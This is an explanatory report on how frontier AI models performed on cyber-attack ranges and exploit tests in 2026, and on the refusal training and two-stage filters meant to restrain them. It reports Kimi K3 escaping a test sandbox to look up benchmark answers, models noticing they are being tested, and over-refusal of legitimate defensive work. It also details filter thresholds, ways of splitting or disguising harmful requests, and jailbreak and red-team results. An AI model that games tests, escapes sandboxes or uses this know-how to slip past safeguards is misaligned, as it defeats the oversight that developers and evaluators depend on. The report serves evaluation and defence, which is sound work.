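### Opus 5 on the cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested early versions of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges and found a smaller gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 than Anthropic did. One range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as a 32-step attack across about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Opus 5 completed it in eight of ten attempts, about as well as Mythos 5.

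Doing Life is a similar range with some basic defences added, such as antivirus software on every machine. No model had completed it by July 2026. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than Mythos 5, but completed fewer steps on average. Opus 5 also failed to complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, but averaged more steps there than Mythos 5. In findings reprinted by Anthropic, AISI judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once they had a foothold.

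A model well behind at writing exploits can still keep up on a simulated attack, probably because the ranges test other skills. AISI builds them around outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials, which are common weaknesses in real networks. An attacker gets through by noticing these weaknesses and linking them together, which takes planning and persistence but perhaps not a new exploit for a well-defended browser. General training improves both skills, whether or not it includes any hacking.

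CyScenarioBench complicates this explanation, because it also tests long, multi-stage attacks and Opus 5 did clearly worse than Mythos 5 on it. AISI made only a few attempts on each range and used early versions of the model, so its results are less precise than the benchmark scores. Still, they suggest that exploit tests alone are not enough to judge restrained training. A developer could lower a model's exploit scores while barely reducing its ability to move through a badly secured network.

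### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and servers on 23 October 2026. It published the weights in early November on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models O'Brien and colleagues trained for their filtering experiment.

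*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), an analysis of Moonshot's launch post, gives the fullest account of the cyber work. As Moonshot scaled up post-training, the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting flaws, although the company had not set out to teach it that. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the mix of reinforcement learning exercises. For the open-weight release, the company removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

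Moonshot had several reasons to be careful. K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). A week before K3.1 Pro launched, China also proposed export controls that would ban technology that uses AI to generate malware and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The reason Moonshot itself gave was a principle about open weights.

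To measure the effect of the removal, Moonshot ran an internal test on the released model and on a version trained without the removal. The test is built on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program for running JavaScript on servers. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the software run arbitrary code with its normal defences switched on. Constantin also gives scores for two other open-weight models.

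| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

Without the removal of security material, the new training raised the score from 33.3% to 90.5%, a gain of 57.2 points. With the removal, the gain was 47.7 points, which is 9.5 points, or about a sixth, smaller. The removal therefore doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker with a handful of flaws to try would hardly notice the difference between a model that succeeds nine times in ten and one that succeeds eight times in ten.

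The scores also suggest that the test is small. All four are exactly what a test of 21 tasks would give, as the last column of the table shows. A test of 42 or 63 tasks would fit too, but 21 is the simplest explanation. In that case, the removal lowered the model's score by two tasks. If two equally skilled models each solved 18 of the 21 tasks on average, and all the tasks were equally hard, the first would still beat the second by two or more about a quarter of the time by luck. The rise from K3's seven tasks to 17 is far too large to be luck. Moonshot's figures are therefore good evidence that exploit skill grew greatly even with security material removed, but rather weak evidence that the removal held it back.

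However, the test may understate the removal's effect, because the version without the removal solved nearly every task and had little room to score higher. A harder test, such as ExploitBench, might have separated the two versions more clearly. When the US and UK governments tested the original K3 in July 2026, NIST reported that it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most cyber-capable models averaged 20. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, where success also means arbitrary code execution. Moonshot's tasks must therefore be considerably easier, and the 81% score on them does not imply that K3.1 Pro would do nearly as well on ExploitBench.

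Moonshot's comparison has a better design than Anthropic's. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with Mythos 5 includes more attempts and a better range of tests, but it can't isolate the effect of training. Moonshot tested two versions of one model whose main known difference is the removal, so the removal is the likely cause of any real gap between them. However, Moonshot chose and ran the test itself, and outsiders can't check the result. Maier suggests that other developers, open and closed, could report the same with-and-without comparison.

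### Why the removal did so little

One likely reason is that K3.1 Pro started from K3, so its weights already held whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Rathi and Radford found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, so a developer who starts filtering late should expect a smaller effect. If K3's mid-training had also included the security material, K3.1 Pro would have started with some of the knowledge that Moonshot was trying to keep out.

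Moonshot may also have left in a good deal of material useful for learning to write exploits. It kept the general coding tasks, and a model can learn some of the same skills from ordinary bug reports and debugging exercises.

For other developers, the most important explanation is that general ability may supply most of the skill. K3.1 Pro had far more practice at long programming jobs, which require the same trial and error as exploit development. That would explain why ten of the twelve extra tasks (if the test has 21) could still be solved after the security material was removed. Opus 5 also fits this explanation, since it improved greatly on Opus 4.8 without training on cyber tasks.

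The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a competing explanation for K3's initial weakness at exploits, which is that Moonshot may have trained it on another model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic's runtime filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of exploits. A model trained on those answers could match Claude at ordinary tasks without learning to write exploits. This is conjecture, but if it is right, filters on a closed model accidentally restrained the training of an open one. Any such effect had faded by October, when Moonshot's own post-training had raised the score on its exploit test from a third to more than four-fifths.

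The removal does not seem to have harmed ordinary programming ability much. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot AI reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. A score for the version without the removal would show whether the removal lowered performance at all. The best argument for this kind of restraint is that even a small reduction in hacking skill may be worth having if users lose nothing else.

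### The outside test of Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 8 December 2026, AISI published its own results for K3.1 Pro in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security measures than AISI's older ones. According to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026), both models used the same agent software and standard hacking tools, and neither had internet access. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and Kimi in its released form, through an online service.

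*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the detailed results. Kimi completed Doing Life in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two of ten. On a harder version of the same range, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close but failed. Neither model completed Zero Energy, the hardest range, though GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5.

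Kimi's three successes in ten attempts, against Mythos 5's two, don't show that Kimi is the better attacker, but they make it hard to argue that it is much worse. The results also show how much a range score depends on the test conditions. Mythos 5 had not completed Doing Life at all in July, so AISI had presumably changed something by December, such as the length of the attempts or the tools. Kimi's score can therefore be compared with Mythos 5's from the same round of tests, but not with Opus 5's failure in July.

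Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not need to jailbreak or modify it, so nobody would need adversarial fine-tuning to bring the model up to this standard. Moonshot's own test suggests that restoring everything it removed would bring only a modest gain.

AISI did not test a version of Kimi without the removal, so its results don't directly measure the removal's effect. They measure the skill that remained, which matters more to most people. As with Opus 5, holding back training in exploit-writing may have had little effect on the different skills that the ranges require. The ranges also had no active defenders, so the usual caution about such tests applies.

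### Staying behind the closed frontier

According to AsiaOne, Moonshot tries to avoid pushing the "absolute frontier" of hacking skill forward with its open-weight models. It wants them to stay behind the best closed ones, and wants the hacking skill of downloadable models to rise only gradually. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro meets this standard because it remains behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months.

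The argument for releasing such a model is that it helps defenders. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that seldom get a security review. A hospital or a small manufacturer may run code that no security firm has looked at, and may be unwilling to send it to another company's servers. Its maintainers also can't count on getting into a trusted access scheme. AISI agrees that open weights have benefits, including private hosting and some kinds of safety research.

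The idea of a gradual rise has some merit too. When closed models reach a new level first, their developers can share them with selected defenders before attackers have anything comparable. AISI likewise treats the gap between closed and open models as advance notice, but the gap is short. In July 2026, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the most cyber-capable closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Kimi's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5, and AISI puts the usual gap at four to seven months. Some organisations can patch their systems in that time, but the old and neglected systems that Moonshot wants to help are the least likely to be patched by then.

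A standard of this kind sets no fixed limit, because the best closed models keep improving. Even if every developer of open models followed it, the skill available to anyone would rise just as fast, a few months behind. Martin cites a forecast from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that open-weight models will probably match the best closed models of late 2026 during 2027.

The standard also compares models' capabilities without accounting for limits on their use. Mythos 5 may be at least as capable as Kimi, but Anthropic decides who uses it and blocks dangerous requests. For an attacker whom Anthropic turns away, the relevant comparison is between Kimi and other models that are free to download. That comparison gives Moonshot a partial defence. On Moonshot's own exploit test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, more than K3.1 Pro's 81.0%, so by that measure the release gave attackers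 little that was new. On AISI's ranges, however, K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5.

Whether Moonshot kept to its principle depends partly on which skill is tested. Moonshot judged K3.1 Pro by its skill at writing exploits, where it may well be behind the best closed models. K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June at attacking whole networks, but remained behind OpenAI's newest models.

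Anthropic makes a similar claim for Opus 5, which it says does not advance the frontier in risky dual-use skills. If that judgment proves wrong, the company can tighten its filters or withdraw the model. AISI published its results about five weeks after Moonshot released Kimi's weights. If AISI had found something much worse, Moonshot could have stopped offering the download and changed its next model, but it could have done nothing about the copies people already had.

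## Tests of refusals taught in training

Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro gained strong hacking skills even though their makers held back cyber training. Developers can still train such models to refuse to help attackers. Refusal training works fairly well on plainly malicious requests, but much less well on requests that could come from either an attacker or a defender, which are very common in cybersecurity.

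### How reinforcement learning teaches refusal

A developer derives examples from its written policy, both of requests the model should refuse and of requests it should help with. For biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a mix of real user conversations, invented conversations, and invented conversations based on real material.

During training, the model writes answers to each request, and a grader, often another language model given the policy, scores them. A refusal scores well if the request was for working ransomware and badly if it was for help patching a web server. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the cycle repeats over many examples.

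The training mixture has to include legitimate requests as well as harmful ones. If every request were harmful, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. When half the requests are legitimate, refusing everything scores only 50%, and the model can improve only by learning to tell the two kinds apart.

Developers also train against jailbreaks. OpenAI uses attacker models to write prompts that get past a model's refusals, then trains the next model to resist them. The new model might have learned to resist only those attackers' prompts, so half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests come from an attacker model that was not used in training.

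Agents can carry out an attack even if they refuse to discuss it, so they need training that covers their actions as well as their words. Since GPT-5.5, OpenAI has added simulated working environments to its training for this purpose, many of them based on real cyber-related sessions.

### From refusing topics to safe partial answers

The simplest policy is to refuse a whole topic. A model trained this way might refuse any question about ransomware, including one from a hospital administrator who wants to know how it spreads. Developers have been moving towards answers that give only the harmless part. The administrator would get an explanation of how ransomware usually enters a network and how to protect backups, but no working code.

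OpenAI's main measure is now its "safe completion" rate, the share of responses and actions that its policies allow. Refusals and harmless partial answers both count as safe completions. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

Partial answers suit dual-use subjects because the model can give everyone the same general explanation, without having to determine who is asking, and leave out the details that mostly help attackers. However, it may still reveal too much. Anthropic found that Opus 5 explained its refusals more fully than Opus 4.8 did, which sometimes revealed more than intended. In one case, Opus 5 declined to help with a coordinated campaign of fake social media posts, but its explanation was detailed enough to help the user anticipate how platforms detect such campaigns.

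### Refusal rates in system cards

Anthropic tests refusals on cyber requests with Claude Code, its coding agent. The test has 61 malicious prompts, such as requests for malware or for software to monitor someone without consent, and 61 legitimate but sensitive ones, such as requests to test a website for vulnerabilities. Each model gets every prompt ten times, for 1,220 runs. Anthropic leaves out the safeguards it may add after release, so the scores reflect the model and its standard Claude Code instructions.

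| Model | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.4% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.3% | 99.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.4% | 91.6% |

Opus 5 failed to refuse about 67 of its 610 malicious runs, although these prompts clearly break Anthropic's rules. It failed on about one in 610 legitimate requests. Sonnet 5 refused about 20 more of the malicious runs but failed on about 50 more of the legitimate ones.

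The small differences in the malicious column may be due to chance. The ten runs of each prompt tend to give the same result, so the effective sample is closer to 61 than to 610, and a refusal rate near 90% could be off by seven or eight percentage points. Sonnet 5's weaker record on legitimate requests is more believable because it also refused more often in a broader test of harmless requests in seven languages (0.59%, compared with 0.09% for Opus 5).

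OpenAI reports average safety scores instead of refusal rates. A score of 0 means the model did something clearly disallowed, and 1 means its behaviour was safe and allowed. The chat scores come from conversations with real users, while the agent scores come from simulated environments, some invented and others based on real sessions. These tests leave out runtime filters.

| Setting | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
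|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with real users | 0.928 | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Agent tasks, invented | 0.975 | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Agent tasks, based on real sessions | 0.963 | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.987 |

Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in the more realistic agent tasks, where OpenAI had concentrated its new training. It fell short of a perfect score by 0.003, compared with 0.015 for Sol. In chat, Astra did worse than Sol, with a shortfall of 0.030 compared with 0.017, and the two smaller GPT-6 models did worse still. OpenAI calls the smaller models' declines in chat modest. The table lists no sample sizes, so it's hard to tell how much of these differences is noise.

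These scores can't be compared with Anthropic's, because the companies use different prompts, policies and grading methods. Each company also writes the policy, trains the model to follow it and grades the results. A high score means that the model does what its developer wants, but outsiders may disagree with the policy. OpenAI's safety score also doesn't measure helpfulness, since a model that refused everything would presumably score close to 1.

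A model with a high average refusal rate can also still fail against a determined user, who can try again after a refusal. If a model refused 89% of malicious requests and each attempt were independent, it would have about a 31% chance of refusing ten in a row (0.89^10). Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again, but a persistent user can also change the prompt. OpenAI therefore runs a harsher test in which attackers adapt over several turns and the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in every attempt. OpenAI says Astra is its most robust frontier model on this test.

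Refusal rates can also shift when a developer updates a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) compares the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol with the July one. The cyber score rose from 0.981 to 0.999 on real users' data and fell from 0.998 to 0.982 on invented data. Both changes are small, but outside tests of refusals can go out of date after an update, as tests of filters can.

### Refusals in agent tasks

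A model that refuses harmful requests in chat may still carry them out in agent tasks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model violated the company's refusal standard on almost none of the harmful chat requests, and on 1% to 2% when users tried to jailbreak it. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, its violation rate was 30%. Both tests cover many kinds of harm besides hacking. xAI said it would explore further safeguards, such as real-time monitoring.

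Anthropic's results don't show the same gap. Its test of malicious computer use gives the model control of a simulated computer and assigns it 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of them, and Opus 4.8 refused 81.7%. Most of the improvement came from tasks that required compiling information on private individuals or forging documents, so it isn't clear that Opus 5 would be any better at refusing to attack a network.

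Refusing is difficult partly because a long task may look harmless at the start. An agent might spend an hour reading code and running ordinary tests before it reaches a step that no legitimate project would need. To refuse at that point, the agent has to notice that the purpose of the work has changed, and training on single questions gives it little practice at this. OpenAI's simulated environments are meant to provide it, and Astra's higher agent score suggests that they help, at least in similar environments.

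A model may recognise that a test environment is artificial. When OpenAI simulated Astra's work on more than 50,000 of its own coding tasks, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.8% of cases, compared with 0.75% in the original work. OpenAI was looking for misbehaviour by the model, not misuse by users, but the same problem could skew refusal tests in either direction. A model that suspects a test might refuse more readily, or it might comply because attacking a computer that belongs to nobody would do no harm.

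### Why intent is hard to read

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common security vulnerabilities, which could come from a tester the owner has hired or from an intruder who has stolen a copy. Authorised testers do much of what intruders do, but under a contract that the model can't see and that an intruder could falsely claim to have. The paper finds that refusal policies block harmless defensive work and also let through malicious requests whose purpose is disguised.

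Anthropic reports that, across several subjects, most of the failures its experts saw in Opus 5 involved harmful requests presented with an innocent-looking purpose. Training the model to give less weight to such explanations would stop some attackers, but it would also make the model refuse more requests from the many users who are telling the truth.

Better training can't fully solve this, because the same words from different people call for different answers. Suppose that a share *p* of the people who send a certain request mean harm. Call the benefit of helping a legitimate user *b* and the damage from helping an attacker *c*. Answering does more good than harm on average when:

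(1 − p) × b > p × c

If helping one attacker does as much harm as helping 20 defenders does good, the model should refuse a request when more than one in 21 of the people sending it are attackers. Refusing also denies help to the defenders, who could be almost 20 in 21 of the senders. Nobody knows precisely what share of senders are attackers, or how the harm of helping one compares with the benefit of helping a defender, so the developer has to guess where to draw the line.

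Information about the user can improve the guess. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra with an adjustable refusal boundary. Under the normal boundary, the model helps with most dual-use work. For accounts it has flagged as higher risk, OpenAI can switch to a stricter boundary that rules out most of that work. A flagged account has a higher *p*, so the model should respond differently to the same request. This is partly a training-time and partly a deployment-time safeguard, because the model learns the behaviour in training but OpenAI decides during use when to apply it.

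Developers can use the same reasoning to loosen restrictions for people they trust. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme gives approved defenders a version that refuses fewer requests. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit under ordinary access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Defenders use these exploits to confirm that a flaw is real, but very few people who ask for one without special access get it, even if their purpose is defensive.

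An attacker can also split a large task into steps that each look harmless. System administrators routinely list the programs on a network, check which of them need updates and copy files between machines, but these can also be steps in a break-in. OpenAI says it plans for users who combine permitted steps across separate sessions, accounts and products. A model with access to only one conversation can't refuse a request because of what happened in another. Only someone who watches the account over time, or several accounts together, has a chance of seeing the whole operation. If the attacker uses a second company's model for some of the steps, neither company sees all of them.

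### Kimi K3, which attempted the attacks

All this assumes that a developer has trained its model to refuse cyberattacks and that the training worked. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, showed little sign of either. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found in July 2026 that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations.

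K3's main limitation was a lack of skill. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, all of it for partial progress. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most cyber-capable US models reached step 28.5. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so the two institutes judged that it could attack small, weakly defended networks without human help once given access.

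The assessment doesn't show how K3's refusals compare with those of US models. The institutes switched off the closed US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, and they published no refusal rate for any model. The tests also used benchmarks and simulated networks, where a model might reasonably conclude that the work was authorised. The result would be more informative if the institutes had also given K3 plainly criminal requests, like those in Anthropic's test.

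A model's lack of cyber skill is a poor substitute for a safeguard, because the next model may have the skill. K3.1 Pro no longer lacked it, and refused none of AISI's tasks.

### The case for refusals

Developers have good reasons to train models to refuse, even though people who have a model's weights can modify it to remove its refusals.

One advantage of refusal training over a runtime filter is cost. The developer pays for the training once, while a filter has to inspect traffic for as long as the model is in use. A refusal is also usually shorter than the answer it replaces, so it costs less to generate.

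Refusals taught in training also apply wherever the model runs. A partner running the model on its own servers gets them automatically, as does an employee using it before release, unless it is a "helpful-only" version. Monitors outside the model can have gaps. For instance, OpenAI's monitor for agents that go beyond their instructions doesn't cover Chat Completions, one of the company's interfaces for programmers. Even with open weights, many people will run a model just as they downloaded it, so its refusals will still prevent some casual misuse.

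Refusals can also stop requests that a filter misses. Logan Kelly, on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, relays results from an OpenAI test of advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its standard safeguards and 2.0% with its system-level cyber guardrails removed, so the model withheld nearly all of this help even without those guardrails. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse far less often, completed 95.0%. Some of that difference reflects extra training in hacking, but most of it is probably due to refusals. The test doesn't show how well those refusals would withstand a skilled jailbreaker.

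Refusals add more protection to a filter when the two miss different requests. Suppose a model fails to refuse 11 in 100 malicious requests, roughly Opus 5's rate in the coding test, and a filter misses 10 in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one request in 100 gets past both. If the filter misses only requests that the model also fails to refuse, ten get past both and the refusals add nothing. For this reason, OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its filters.

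Refusals and filters can also each provide protection when the other fails by accident. SecureBio, an outside testing group, describes such a failure in biology in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It found that an early version of the model with its filters off rarely refused requests for help evading screening, although the earlier GPT-6 Astra had refused them. Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October 2026 and received updated versions a week later, including one that refused every request in that test even without the filters.

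## Tests of filters that run alongside the model

Refusal training leaves gaps, mostly where a harmful request looks like ordinary security work. Developers of closed models therefore also run filters that can stop an exchange even when the model would answer. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a good test case because it has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, whose hacking skill Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release. Filters are the main difference between the two models, so attempts to get hacking help from Fable 5 largely test its filters.

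### How a filter reads an exchange

Anthropic's earlier filters used two classifiers, one to check the user's prompt and another to check the model's answer without the prompt. That arrangement can miss an answer that looks harmless alone but is harmful in reply to a particular question. In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier". It checks the prompt, then checks the answer a batch of tokens at a time as the model writes it, and can stop the answer partway through.

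Testers found 13 serious ways past the old pair of classifiers in 695,000 queries and two past the exchange classifier in 226,000, about half as many per query. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, because a larger model had to check every answer. The team brought the cost back down by checking in two stages. A cheap classifier screens all the traffic, and a more accurate one checks only what the first one flags. A flag at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so many false alarms are acceptable there.

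The cheapest kind of first stage is a probe. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which carry information about the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ is a function that converts any total to a number between 0 and 1. The main model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

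One odd token can set off a probe by accident, so the team trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens. When the probe flags an exchange, the final score is 55% the probe's and 45% the second classifier's. Suppose positive scores mean harmful, the cut-off is zero, and the probe gives +2 while the classifier gives −3. The combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the answer continues. Combining the scores helps because the two make fairly different mistakes, perhaps because the probe uses the model's internal activity and the classifier uses the text.

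### What a filter costs to run

| Anthropic's system | Compute, compared with the old pair | Serious flaws found per million test queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The first published version of these filters added about 23% to the compute needed to run the model. If the old pair added about the same amount, 3.5% of that is a little under 1%, which fits the figure of about 1% in Anthropic's summary of the work. Anthropic tested the final version on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or one query in 2,000. The second stage therefore cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges the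 probe sent it.

The evidence that the new system is cheaper is much stronger than the evidence that it is more robust. Its robustness figure rests on one serious flaw, which testers found in about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours. If the new system were as weak as the old pair, testers would have found 3.7 flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

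All these figures come from a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A filter for hacking will probably use more compute and interrupt more legitimate work. Few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents for innocent reasons, but programmers often ask about bugs, so a cyber probe will have to pass more traffic to the compute-heavy second stage.

### Four categories of cyber request

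Fable 5's cyber filter has the same two-stage design. Anthropic trained it on examples of exchanges that break the company's rules, variations that imitate the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and attacks generated by automated attackers. It weighted the data towards long agent tasks because those would let someone misuse the model on a large scale. In the month before launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards.

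After the launch, Anthropic published the four categories that the filter is supposed to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until there are better ways to limit access to trusted people |
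| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, studying malware to see how it works | Allow |

An activity's category doesn't depend on whether defenders ever do it. Defenders regularly practise evading detection, for example, but Anthropic prohibits it because it helps attackers far more than defenders and is common in real attacks. Penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission) is in the high-risk category because the filter can't check that permission.

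The rule on finding flaws is unusual because it depends on what other companies' models can do. Fable 5 is allowed to help find a flaw if many available models could also find it, but not a complex flaw that normally takes a top expert to find. As other models improve, Anthropic's rule should allow help with more flaws. However, a classifier can only estimate a flaw's difficulty from the text, and this seems hard to do before anyone has found the flaw.

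### What happens after a flag

In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and the user sees a notice. According to the stronger model's system card (Anthropic, 2026), the company's API blocks the request by default and returns a category for the refusal, but developers can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

A fallback to a weaker model helps someone whose harmless request set off the filter more than a refusal would, and it limits how much help an attacker can get. Opus 4.8 completed some of the Firefox exploits with its safeguards off, so Axios' launch-day article *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* went too far in stating that the model lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. In normal use, though, Opus 4.8 also has its own cyber safeguards. Fable 5 hands flagged requests to the most recent Opus model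 on most interfaces, so each new, more capable Opus will raise the level of help available after a flag unless its own safeguards get stronger too.

### The safety margin

Every filter blocks whatever scores above a cut-off. Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 100 and clearly harmful ones usually score above 70. If the cut-off is 70, an attacker only has to disguise a harmful request well enough to score 65. Lowering the cut-off to 40 adds a safety margin, because the disguise then has to reduce the score by more than 30 points. But the filter will also block every harmless request that scores between 40 and 70.

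Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the margin for this model as much larger than in any earlier launch. The company accepted more false alarms to make the model's other abilities widely available. At launch, the filters for all subjects combined triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The margin also makes many jailbreaks less useful. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds. A minor jailbreak only gets a request past the filter if the request is ambiguous or lies in the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic considered all reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 to be minor. The distinction is sensible, but Anthropic both runs the filter and decides where the margin ends, and therefore which failures count as minor.

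### Tests before the launch

Anthropic first tested whether the filter detected hacking when nobody tried to hide it. On ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the filter flagged 407 of 410 runs. It took an average of 27 turns to flag a run, so the agent had often done some work by then, though this may have been harmless preparation.

The filters also had a large effect on tests involving known flaws. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 previously discovered flaws from a general description of each. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8% on the first try. Anthropic reports in its launch post that, with the fallback turned off, the filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyber tests. Endor Labs, a software security company, lists CyberGym among them. These tests also involved no attempt to evade the filters.

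Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual safeguards. The attacker had 400 turns to get the target model to complete a short hacking task, and it could go back and try again when the filter blocked it. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, it succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8 with that model's own filters. Against Opus 4.7, it succeeded on 73% of tasks. Most of the tasks were simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote server, so the 5.4% may overstate what an attacker could do in practice. Anthropic had not seen a successful jailbreak of its live system on more complex and realistic tasks.

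People outside the company also attacked the filters, with the results that Anthropic gives in the system card:

| Testers | Target | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on single tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Single answers within hours, later some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable complete attack |
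| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak, about five more seeking a universal one | An exploit for a Firefox flaw and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No help with any harmful single request |

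The 1,000 hours of testing are weaker evidence than they sound. Nearly all of the testing was on Opus 4.8, with filters that were similar but not identical, because each probe has to be trained on the model it reads. The 100,000 attempts averaged only 36 seconds each, so most were probably quick tries. Participants also could not automate their attacks heavily or go back a step after a block, both of which a serious attacker would want to do. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the US government, AISI and outside organisations spent thousands of hours testing and also found no universal jailbreak.

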